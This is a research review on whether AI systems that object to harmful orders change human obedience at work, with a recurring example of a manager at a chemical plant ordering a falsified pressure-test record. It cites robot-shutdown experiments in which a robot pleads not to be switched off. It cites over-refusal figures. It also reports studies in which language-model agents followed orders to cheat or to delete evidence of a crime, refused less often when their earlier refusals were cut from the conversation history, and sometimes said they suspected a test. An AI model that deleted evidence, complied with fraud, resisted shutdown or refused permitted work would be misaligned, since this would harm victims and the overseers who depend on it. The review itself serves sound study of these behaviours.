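When a person and a machine give conflicting instructions, people usually follow the person. In *He said, she said, it said*, Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović (2017) had a human experimenter and a robot give participants contradictory instructions. They varied how much authority the experimenter seemed to have and whether the robot belonged to the participant's group. At the end, the experimenter told participants to switch the robot off and the robot told them not to. Participants defied the experimenter when the experimenter seemed to have little authority and the robot belonged to their group. Otherwise, they usually followed the human, according to a summary of the study in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024).

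Participants typically did what the robot asked when the request was trivial, such as moving to another chair, but not when it concerned how to diagnose and talk to patients in a simulated medical task. Falsifying a safety record is closer to the medical task. Pusceddu and colleagues also conclude from this work that people mainly follow a robot's advice when little seems to depend on it.

Some evidence suggests that when a person and a machine disagree, the person prevails because of their authority rather than because they are human. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) mentions an experiment in which participants worked with a person and a robot and were more influenced by whichever held authority. This is encouraging because people might listen to a machine that says stop if it had authority, but very few workplaces put software above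 the manager.

In a more recent experiment, people were more likely to do what the robot asked. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, had 106 students in Hungary do a simple route-finding task with a Nao robot. The experimenter had told them beforehand to switch it off when they finished. As they reached for the button, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) didn't switch it off.

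That is surprising beside Bartneck's experiment, in which all 38 participants switched off a begging robot. Timing may explain some of the difference. Bartneck's participants received the instruction by walkie-talkie just before the robot began to plead, while the Hungarian students had received theirs before the task. The way of counting may explain more, because the count included any student who told the experimenter that they didn't want to switch the robot off or didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that switching it off was safe and wouldn't harm the robot, and the description of the procedure suggests that they all did so in the end. If so, the robot's plea made a third of the students hesitate, but one reassuring sentence from a person was enough to get them to switch it off.

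Asking can still help, because an employee who goes back to her manager and says "it won't let me, are you sure?" makes him repeat the order, and he may not want to. Much then depends on his reply. The experimenter was telling the truth when he told the students that no harm would follow, but a manager could give the same assurance falsely.

Őrsi and colleagues also varied whether the student had worked as the robot's equal, supervised it, or only talked to it. The role made no significant difference to how many hesitated, though supervisors rejected the plea faster and took longer to accept it. Students with more positive attitudes to robots were more likely to leave it on, and so were those who felt tense about the request. Since every robot pleaded, the study can't show how many students would have left the robot on if it hadn't.

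### Orders to overrule a machine

If software objects to a manager's order, the manager may tell the employee to get around it or shut it down. Wright, Dang and Sebo (2025) studied orders like these in *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off*, but their manager was also a robot. Fifty visitors to a research centre in Chicago built block towers with two small robots, Kit, which fetched the blocks, and Alex, which supervised. Kit kept making mistakes, and Alex told the participant first to fetch the right block themselves, then to pick Kit up and move it, and finally to switch Kit off and finish alone.

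For half of the participants, the robots acted as a team that had trained together and liked working together. For the other half, the robots had never worked together. People carried out 25% of Alex's instructions when the robots were a team, compared with 43% when they weren't. When Kit pushed a block into a wall and got stuck, 11 of the 25 people with the robot team helped it instead of moving it away, compared with 4 of the other 25. Fifteen of the 50 participants switched Kit off, and five of them apologised to it.

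These people disobeyed most of their orders, which is unusual in obedience research. Nobody had told them they had to obey Alex, a toy-sized robot with no power over them. Some may also have been reluctant to handle the equipment. They followed the instruction to fetch a block most often (56%) and the instruction to move Kit least often (16%), even though switching Kit off was meant to be more drastic. We can therefore infer little from the results about how people would respond to a human manager.

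The effect of the relationship between the robots is more useful. Kit never objected to anything, yet a few lines of friendly dialogue between the robots made people less willing to push it aside. Wright and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt part of the group, or may have copied the tolerance that the robots showed each other. Employees at a plant might likewise hesitate to bypass safety software if their managers speak of it as part of the team. They might hesitate less if the manager who orders them to bypass it has complained about it for months.

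### A second authority, a peer or a faulty tool?

The employee could see the objecting AI in any of these ways, and each leads to a different prediction about what happens when her manager insists.

| How she sees the AI | What should make its objection stronger | What the manager can say to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| A second authority | Backing from someone above him | "I decide what that system enforces" |
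| A peer | Standing by the objection when he argues | "It doesn't have to answer for this, you do" |
| A faulty tool | A specific reason that she can check | "It always does that" |

If an employee sees the AI as an authority, her obedience to her manager could fall as sharply as obedience did when Milgram's experimenters disagreed, because stopping would be a way of complying with the AI. If she sees it as a peer, the effect is harder to predict, since refusing peers had a very large effect in Milgram's laboratory and little or none in Burger's. If she sees it as a faulty tool, its objection will delay her only until her manager explains it away.

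The faulty tool seems the most likely of the three when a manager is present and nobody has said that the software has any authority. In these experiments, people deferred to machines mostly when they were unsure of a fact or when researchers had put the machine in charge. Neither applies to an employee who knows that the test never happened. Automation bias should help the AI more if she doesn't know, for example because her manager has told her that the night shift did the test and the software reports that there is no reading. The software's report would then contradict her manager about what happened rather than about what she should do.

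An experimenter could test which view people take by varying the manager's answer. After the AI objects, some participants would hear him say that he outranks the software, others that the software won't be the one held responsible, and others that it often raises false alarms. The answer that restored the most obedience would show why the objection had made people less obedient. One group should hear him repeat the order without mentioning the AI, because a real manager may well do that.

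## Can people become less watchful because they expect the AI to object?

When an AI objects to some orders, people may take its silence about the others as approval. If the plant's software usually objects to unsafe entries, an employee may assume that an entry is fine when the software doesn't object. She could then become more willing to disobey the orders it objects to, but less willing to disobey the rest.

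### How much an AI's silence is worth

Suppose managers at the plant give 1,000 orders in a year, and 200 of them are harmful. The AI objects to 80% of the harmful orders and 5% of the harmless ones. It objects correctly 160 times and wrongly 40 times, so 80% of its objections are right. Of the 800 orders it doesn't object to, 40 are harmful. That is 5%, compared with 20% of all orders, so an employee has good reason to relax when the AI doesn't object.

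Her trust becomes a problem if the AI is worse at catching harmful orders than she thinks. If it catches only 20% of them, it leaves 920 orders unopposed, and 160 of those (17%) are harmful. Its silence is now almost no evidence that an order is harmless, but if she trusts it as before, she will still assume that only 5% of unopposed orders are harmful.

An AI can also object too much by refusing harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*. Suppose 200 of 1,000 orders are harmful. If the AI objects to 80% of the harmful orders and 40% of the harmless ones, it makes 480 objections, and only a third of them are right. Its silence is still fairly reassuring, but people have good reason to doubt its objections.

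| What the AI objects to (invented) | Harmful orders among those it doesn't oppose | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of harmful orders, 5% of harmless ones | 40 of 800 (5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| 20% of harmful orders, 5% of harmless ones | 160 of 920 (17%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| 80% of harmful orders, 40% of harmless ones | 40 of 520 (8%) | 160 of 480 (33%) |

Whether the AI reduces obedience overall depends on what the employee would have done without it. Suppose she receives 200 harmful orders, and without the AI would notice and refuse 30% of them and carry out the other 140. With the AI, she refuses half of the harmful orders it objects to, but no longer checks the ones it lets through. If the AI catches 80% of the harmful orders, she carries out 120: 80 that it objected to and 40 that it missed. If it catches only 20%, she carries out 180: 20 that it objected to and 160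 that it missed. On these assumptions, the AI has to catch more than 60% of harmful orders for her to carry out fewer than she would without it. A study that looked only at the orders the AI objected to would not show this, because with either AI she refuses half of those, up from 30%.

This applies only to orders whose harm an employee can't see for herself. If she is told to record a pass for a test that nobody did, she already knows the entry is false, and the AI's silence can't persuade her otherwise. But she might infer from the silence that the company, which chose the software, tolerates such entries, or that her colleagues have been making them without trouble. Milgram thought the confederates who defied the experimenter showed participants that defiance was a natural reaction. An AI that doesn't object could similarly make compliance seem natural.

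### Headlines without a warning

The best evidence that people draw conclusions from a missing warning comes from research on news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a reader who sees warnings on some false headlines. When a headline has no warning, she can't tell whether fact-checkers approved it or never checked it. As long as she thinks they might have checked it, the model predicts that the missing warning will make her believe the headline a little more, whatever she believed beforehand.

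They then tested the prediction on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. For the other group, half of the false headlines carried a label saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried them from 0.220 to 0.187 and raised the average for the other false headlines to 0.229. Both effects were very small, perhaps because many people overlooked the labels.

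In a second study, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried a warning, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

With 12 of the 16 false headlines stamped, 16 of the 20 unstamped ones were true, so readers were right on average to trust unstamped headlines more. As in the plant example, the harm came from the few false ones that had no stamp. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that warnings would increase the spread of false news overall if fewer than about a third of false headlines carried one. That threshold is lower than the 60% in the plant example because the readers became only somewhat more trusting, while the imaginary employee stopped checking altogether.

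The second study also tested a remedy by showing a third group "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines as well, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. People in this group would have shared 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, slightly fewer than people who saw no stamps. The share who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. The plant's software could similarly mark the entries it has compared with a pressure reading, so that an unmarked entry means only that the software hasn't checked it.

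The same pattern appears with labels on AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of which contained AI images. Labelling three of those six reduced belief in the labelled images and made the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. The second effect was about a fifth as large as the first. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. The labels in these studies were about AI, but no AI objected to anything and the participants had no orders to follow, so these studies, like the headline studies, are analogies for the plant.

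### Do people treat an AI's silence the same way?

Nahar's experiment is the closest thing to a direct test. It found that an AI's refusals didn't make its other answers look more accurate to users. They should have if users assumed that any answer the AI gave had passed a check. But users had no particular reason to think the AI was also screening its answers for errors, let alone for harm.

The students in Skitka's study, by contrast, knew that their aid was supposed to prompt them when something needed a response, and they missed far more events when it gave no prompt. People may rely on a lack of warnings from a machine mainly when they expect it to warn them. If so, a company that advertises its software as a safeguard against false records creates more of this reliance than one that installs the same software to save typing.

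In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents at work, participants said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time or when they felt confident in the AI. One said a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and made them check more. Software developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) disagreed about whether coding assistants make them less alert to security problems. One said he had become lazy and no longer read the code line by line, though he thought the gain in productivity was worth it.

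These are people's own accounts of AI help in general, not of an AI that sometimes objects. They still suggest that the danger lies in tasks that seem low-stakes, where people let their attention drop. An employee would probably look hard at an order to vent gas near a school, whatever the software did, but might look less closely at a pressure test among forty routine entries.

Instead of just staying silent, an AI may offer reassurance it has no basis for. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested an assistant that had no access to official weather alerts. When an alert was active, the assistant described conditions as calm or free of threat 37.7% of the time. Giving it the alert data eliminated these errors. Instructing it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts did not help. It made the disclosure in only 12 of 69 answers, and 31 of the 69 still described calm conditions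 or no immediate threat.

The paper recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked", which would serve the same purpose as the "TRUE" stamps. At the plant, the employee should act very differently after reading "this entry matches the log" than after reading "I can't see the log", but software that just accepts the entry shows her neither message. The weather study measured what the assistant wrote, so it can't show how many people would have stayed outdoors.

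To measure the effect on obedience, researchers would have to include harmful orders that the AI misses. One group of participants could work through a series of orders beside an AI that objects to some of them, while another group works through the same series without an AI. If the first group carried out more of the harmful orders that the AI missed than the second group did, the AI's silence would have made them less watchful. The harm in those orders would need to be noticeable to anyone who checked, but not so obvious that everyone saw it immediately.

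### When most objections are wrong

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that produces too many warnings. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy, an unsafe dose or a dangerous combination. These systems are only an analogy for modern AI, because most apply fixed rules and the doctor is usually giving the order rather than obeying one. But the people using them are professionals doing their real jobs, often with a patient's safety at stake.

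Clinicians override most of the warnings they get from computerized ordering systems. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that the system at two Saudi hospitals produced about 4.4 million alerts, and staff overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, it produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

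Overriding an alert is often appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, although the researchers had picked types of alert that doctors often overrode. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care, because the alert may be a duplicate or the patient may be a known exception.

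People may stop distinguishing good alerts from bad ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. One of the studies in Poly's review, by Nanji and colleagues, found a pattern consistent with this. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Clinicians therefore dismissed the mostly valid kidney warnings about as often as the mostly needless allergy warnings, though they evidently weren't ignoring everything, since they overrode only 29% of the alerts about duplicate drugs.

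Alerts can still be worth having. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and 58 of them found that alerts improved prescribing. However, most of the studies didn't meet the review's quality criteria, and the benefit was less common in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56). These results are compatible with high override rates, because a system whose alerts are overridden nine times in ten still does some good if the tenth alert prevents an overdose.

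AI systems also show signs of over-refusal. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which an older language model, Llama 3.1, had the lowest rate of invented answers but declined 57% of the questions it could have answered. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen warnings about chatbots, 13 participants described at least one warning as false, irrelevant, inconsistent or too cautious. They found a warning most useful when it named a specific problem and fitted the conversation.

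No comparable figures exist for how often people override an AI's moral objections at work. But the plant employee would see such objections every day, as doctors see alerts. If the AI objected to 40% of harmless orders, it would annoy her and give her hundreds of chances to get used to clicking past its objections.

Some employees might instead take every objection seriously and begin to distrust legitimate orders. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which deliberately misplaced misinformation warnings made authentic content less credible. At a chemical plant, refusing a harmless order can be dangerous, for example if the order is to open a relief valve.

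### Alerts that block the order

If people click past warnings, a company may make that harder to do. Penn Medicine describes a trial in which nearly 2,000 clinicians received either a "nearly hard stop", an alert that came close to blocking the order, or the hospitals' existing intervention by pharmacists. The trial concerned orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can be dangerous when taken with it. Clinicians complied with 57.2% of the hard stops, meaning that they didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the pharmacist group.

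The university's ethics board halted the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received treatment late. The drug combination is usually a mistake, but these patients needed it promptly, and the hard stop blocked their doctors too. Making an objection harder to ignore therefore increases the harm done when it is wrong. It would be unwise to let an AI block orders if its objections are right only a third of the time.

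The trial also can't show that the hard stop changed anyone's mind, since a doctor who gives up because the system blocks a prescription may still think the prescription was fine. A hard stop at the plant might even make the employee less watchful, because someone who knows that the system blocks forbidden entries can easily assume that any entry it accepts is permitted.

### Who feels responsible?

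People who expect a machine to catch harmful orders may also feel less responsible for catching them. Even the employee who knows the entry is false may think that if it were serious, stopping it would be the software's job.

A re-analysis of Burger's experiment suggests that such a feeling would matter. Burger, Girgis and Manning examined what participants said during the sessions and in interviews afterwards. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that those who expressed a sense of responsibility for their actions were the least likely to go past 150 volts. People who voiced more concern for the learner needed more prods but were just as likely to continue.

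This is a correlation, and what participants did may partly explain how responsible they said they felt. Those who had just refused had reason to describe themselves as responsible, while those who had continued may have preferred to say that the experimenter was in charge. The experimenter encouraged that view by telling anyone who asked that he was responsible for any harm to the learner. A manager who says "the system would have flagged it" gives the employee a similar excuse. But Burger's study didn't test whether people shift responsibility to a machine, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

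In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI greyed out some that it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one action available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

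People given only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those given two, four or six felt about equally responsible. Taking away bad options evidently didn't make people feel less responsible, as long as they still had a real choice. People given one action could reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone.

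This is fairly reassuring about an AI that only comments. The plant employee can still make the entry or leave it blank if the software doesn't object, so the lack of an objection shouldn't stop her from feeling responsible. Leib's participants also considered themselves mainly responsible after reading AI advice. A form that offers her a single approved entry would be more worrying. But the drone study measured how responsible people felt when nobody was ordering them to do something wrong. A feeling reported on a questionnaire may not be strong enough to make someone defy a manager.

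People can also put in less effort without feeling any less responsible. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for it in people working with a robot. Participants searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards. Both groups searched nearly all of each board, but late in the experiment those working with the robot found fewer defects. Apparently they were still looking but had stopped paying full attention. An employee might likewise read every order without full attention and honestly report that she checks them all.

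Responses to medical alerts suggest that people may pass responsibility to one another when software raises an objection. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Some of those who left a comment said the matter was another physician's responsibility, which may well have been true, since kidney patients often have a specialist. At the plant, the employee could likewise leave the objection to the night shift, and the night shift could leave it to the safety office, without anybody refusing to sign.

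### Moral licensing

*Moral licensing* is the idea that people who have recently done something good feel freer to do something bad. An employee who refused to make a false entry in March might feel entitled to let one pass in April. The good deed may not have to be her own. In 2011 the psychologist Maryam Kouchaki reported five studies in which people were more willing to express prejudice when members of their group had already shown they were unprejudiced. If the employee thinks of the AI as part of her team, its objection might also make her feel freer to let a false entry pass.

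The evidence for licensing once looked solid. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin reported that people gave less to charity after writing about themselves with words such as "generous" and "kind". In a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 licensing studies, Irene Blanken and colleagues found a small-to-medium average effect of 0.31 standard deviations.

But Blanken and colleagues failed in all three of their attempts to reproduce results from Sachdeva's paper. Jan Urban and colleagues also failed three times to repeat a well-known finding that people cheat more after choosing environmentally friendly products. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott re-analysed the published evidence, correcting for journals' tendency to favour positive results. One method of correction reduced the estimated effect to about zero and another to 0.18 standard deviations. If the larger figure is right, an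 experiment would need nearly 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

None of these studies involved an AI, and the obedience experiments show no sign that people feel licensed to obey when someone else refuses. Obedience fell sharply after Milgram's rebels quit and was, if anything, slightly lower after Burger's did. Licensing therefore seems a weaker reason for concern than the possibility that the employee thinks the objecting has already been done.

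The two would also have different effects. If the AI's objection gave her moral credit, she should also become a little more willing to do wrong in unrelated matters, such as padding an expense claim. If she only feels that the AI has already objected for her, the effect should be limited to the order it objected to, and it should shrink if her manager asks her to record her own view before she sees the AI's.

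## What changes when AI replaces people who might have refused?

So far, the manager has needed the plant employee's cooperation to produce the false record, though the AI could influence her decision. If he can hand the whole job to an AI agent, she no longer has a decision to make. This matters more for larger wrongs, which usually need many people. To hide a year of missed pressure tests, the manager might need a technician, a records clerk, a safety officer, an accountant and a lawyer, and any one of them could refuse.

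### Asking people and machines to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how often people and machines carry out dishonest instructions in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report die rolls on their behalf. As in Leib's experiment, higher reports earned more money. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus by following the instructions, while the language model GPT-4 acted as the machine agent. A second task involved declaring income, which was taxed at 35%. The tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity.

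*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that humans and GPT-4 both followed more than 96% of honest instructions. But when instructed to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, humans complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax task, humans complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time.

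Köbis and colleagues think that lying for someone else is a moral burden for people but not for machines. Differences in how the instructions were worded can't explain the gap between people and machines, because it remained when each received the instructions meant for the other.

Employees would probably refuse less often than these human agents did. The agents gave up only a small bonus and never met the person they disobeyed. In Milgram's study, the experimenter was in the room, and 62.5% of participants obeyed. Where people fear for their jobs, replacing them with a machine like GPT-4 would therefore remove fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

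### Orders that nobody has to give

Delegation also changed what people asked for. In two earlier experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, some people reported ten die rolls themselves and others had a machine report for them. Some of those who used the machine told it what to report for each number on the die. Others chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, or set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

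| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting the dial | About 15% |

People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, while people who used the dial could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans to. In the tax task, they wanted machines to declare 83% of the income on average and human agents to declare 85%. The form of the instructions therefore mattered much more than whether a machine or a person received them.

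A manager could tell an AI agent to "keep the pressure-test file complete" without ever mentioning false entries. A human clerk given the same instruction might ask what to do about the tests that nobody carried out, and the manager would then have to either order the clerk to invent results or drop the idea. If an agent fills the gaps without asking, the manager never has to make that choice, and his staff never receive an order they could refuse.

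### Which safeguards worked

Köbis's team then tried to make GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 refuse, using three messages. The first said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, the second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third said that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. The team put each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

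Without a message, Llama followed 79% of the requests for full cheating and the other three models followed 98%. The messages generally reduced compliance, whereas advice to be honest had barely changed what Leib's human participants reported. The explicit prohibition at the end of the request reduced compliance most in both tasks. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded most readily to the messages.

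The most effective safeguard is an explicit ban on a particular wrong, but it is the hardest to use widely because someone has to foresee that wrong. The plant could tell the AI in every request not to record a pass without a pressure reading. That instruction wouldn't stop the AI from backdating an inspection or deleting a complaint, and a manager who controls the software could remove it.

### How often newer models refuse

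Those four models are now old, and newer measurements show very large differences between models. In January 2026, Rivasseau's *I must delete the evidence* tested 16 models as agents monitoring staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud and plans to tell the authorities. The chief executive invites him to the basement, and the employee writes to a colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the agent that he has taken care of the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

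Each model faced the scenario ten times. Twelve of the 16 deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. Rivasseau had strongly encouraged obedience by telling the agents that their main goal was to protect the firm's profits and that they should delete messages that could create legal liability. The refusals are also difficult to interpret. The scenario resembled a published safety test, and when Rivasseau asked the four refusing models whether they were in a test, some answered that they were, though the question itself may have given them the idea.

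In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 open models in the teacher's role. The models had 12 shock buttons, and the experimenter answered refusals with up to five prods. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, or 20%. Three models accounted for 63 of those trials, two gave the final shock once each, and six never did. By this measure, most of the models were less obedient than Milgram's participants, which the paper's title doesn't suggest.

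However, obedience depended on how the surrounding software handled the conversation. When it deleted the models' comments from the record of earlier turns and kept only whether they had pressed the button, final shocks rose from 65 to 105. DeepSeek-V3 went from none to 18 out of 30. Companies often shorten an agent's history this way to save money. Some refusals also broke the required answer format, so the software discarded them and asked again. Unlike a human clerk, who would remember refusing, the model then had no record of its refusal, and it sometimes complied on the next attempt.

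The newest figures are more encouraging. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a scripted teammate repeatedly pressed 18 models to take unsafe shortcuts. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of these tests, while seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 75%. The leading models also reported a teammate's misconduct every time. But the pressure came from an equal, so the results don't show how these models respond to a chief executive.

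The same models passed 81% of the time when they took over work in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record, compared with 97% when nothing was wrong. An AI that would refuse to falsify the plant's log might therefore still build on a log that someone else had falsified.

### Five people, or one person and four copies

Suppose a harmful order in an organisation needs five people to comply, and each does so independently with probability 0.42, the human rate in the die-roll task. The probability that all five comply is 0.42⁵, or about 1%. If four of them are replaced with copies of one model that always decide alike and comply with probability 0.93, the order depends on two independent decisions instead of five. The probability that it is carried out rises to 0.42 × 0.93, or about 39%.

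The last column below repeats the calculation for a model that complies only 5% of the time, roughly how often the leading models failed Wu's tests.

| Who has to comply | Order succeeds if the model complies 93% of the time | Order succeeds if the model complies 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Four people, one copy | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Three people, two copies | 6.9% | 0.4% |
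| Two people, three copies | 16% | 0.9% |
| One person, four copies | 39% | 2.1% |
| Five copies | 93% | 5% |

Even a model that refuses 95% of the time makes the order more likely to succeed once it replaces four of the five people. To match those four people as a check, it would have to refuse at least about 97% of the time. A single refusal rate can therefore be misleading, because a model may refuse far more often than any of the people it replaces and still be a weaker safeguard than all of them together.

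These figures depend on several assumptions. All five have to cooperate, and the manager can't replace anyone who refuses. The people decide independently and are equally likely to comply, and the one who remains is no more likely to comply because the AI did. The AI copies always agree.

The assumption that the copies decide alike is plausible for a single request, since 11 of Rivasseau's 16 models made the same choice in all ten runs. But copies doing different jobs would see different requests, and some might see only a harmless-looking part of the plan. If the four copies each complied 93% of the time but decided independently, the order would succeed 31% of the time, so the assumption makes only a modest difference.

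The assumption that people decide independently matters much more. Five colleagues share a boss, fear the same punishment and watch one another. If they always acted together, they would all comply 42% of the time, and replacing four of them would change almost nothing. Automation therefore removes the most protection from organisations whose staff decide independently. The colleagues might also be more obedient than Köbis's participants. At Milgram's baseline rate of 62.5%, five people deciding independently would all comply about 10% of the time.

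If a model refuses, the manager can also reword the request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts worked. A lawyer who heard the same improper request 20 times would remember the earlier ones and might tell someone.

### People who only assist

The people who remain may also become more willing to obey, because an AI agent could take over the harmful step and leave them with supporting work. In one version of Milgram's experiment, a confederate pressed the switches and the participant only read out the word pairs. Haslam and colleagues list 37 of 40 participants (92.5%) as continuing to the end in that version, compared with 62.5% in the baseline.

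The increase of 30 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 13 to 47 points. Having an obedient colleague in the room may explain some of the increase. But only 29 of 40 participants went to the end when they pressed the switches themselves while colleagues urged them to obey, so not pressing the switches probably mattered too.

If the one person left in the chain of five only assists, and so complies 92.5% of the time instead of 42%, the chance that the order succeeds rises from 39% to 86%. The two compliance rates come from very different experiments, so this calculation illustrates the direction of the effect better than its size. Also, in Milgram's condition, which produced the 92.5% rate, a man gave the shocks rather than a machine. People might feel more responsible for what a machine does, because it can't share the blame, or less responsible, because they see the decision as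 the system's. People who told a robot when to shock a victim ordered about as many shocks as people who told a human, which suggests that the difference may be small.

Assisting might mean uploading a file, approving a batch of entries or keeping the server running, none of which feels much like falsifying a safety record. A company that wants its staff to keep refusing harmful orders could have one person approve each result under their own name, so that someone still has to take part directly.

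Leaders of human organisations also have to stay close to the people they command. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave participants only a phone number, 9 of 40 continued to 450 volts, and when he gave them recorded instructions instead, 15 of 40 did. Software probably needs less such supervision, so a manager could leave an agent to falsify records overnight even if he couldn't count on a night clerk to do it.

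### Does one refusal lead to others?

The calculation with five people treats each refusal as independent of the others, but people often wait to see what others do. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His example was a riot, but the model also applies to refusals.

In a group of 100 employees with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 refuses without waiting for anyone. That refusal is enough for the person with threshold 1, their two refusals are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 refuse. An almost identical group, in which the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, would produce only one refusal, because everyone except the first employee would need at least two others to refuse first.

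A visible refusal by an AI could restart the stalled chain. If employees count it as equal to a colleague's, they see two refusals. Both people with threshold 2 then join, which brings the total to four, and the chain continues to the end. If employees count the AI's refusal as half a colleague's, the total is 1.5 and no one else joins. A small difference in how people regard the AI can therefore have a very large effect if it brings the total up to someone's threshold, and no effect otherwise.

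Replacing people can also stop refusal from spreading. Suppose that, in the original group, the plant replaces the employee with threshold 10 with an AI that complies. The ten people with thresholds 0 to 9 refuse. The next person needs 11 refusals but sees only ten, so the remaining 89 people obey. If the AI instead replaces the person with threshold 0, nobody refuses.

Real workplaces aren't this fragile. Several people usually share a threshold, so one missing person rarely stops everyone else, and most employees see only a few of their colleagues. Nobody can measure the thresholds in advance, but the model does explain why the average willingness to refuse poorly predicts what a group will do. It also fits Milgram's rebel condition, where participants quit at different points.

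Whether people count an AI's refusal depends partly on why they wait for others to refuse first. An employee may wait because she isn't sure the order is wrong. A refusal from an AI she considers competent could then count as much as a colleague's, though refusals from ten copies of that AI should count as only one. Or she may wait because a manager can't fire thirty people at once, in which case an AI's refusal doesn't make her any safer.

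For a refusal to influence other people, they also have to learn about it. The models Rivasseau tested declined to delete the evidence in 55 of 160 runs, but they tried to get help or alert someone in only 16 of those. In the other 39, the model either refused to respond or told the chief executive that it wouldn't comply, so the rest of the staff would not have known about the refusal. When a person refuses an order in an office, colleagues nearby usually notice.

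The refusal should also be recognisable as an objection. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse harmful requests, found that the models complied with 21% of such requests overall, ranging from 8% for one model to 38% for another. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Three older models mostly gave no reason. An employee who sees only "I can't help with that" on a colleague's screen has little reason to count it towards her own threshold for refusing.

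### Nurses alone and nurses with colleagues

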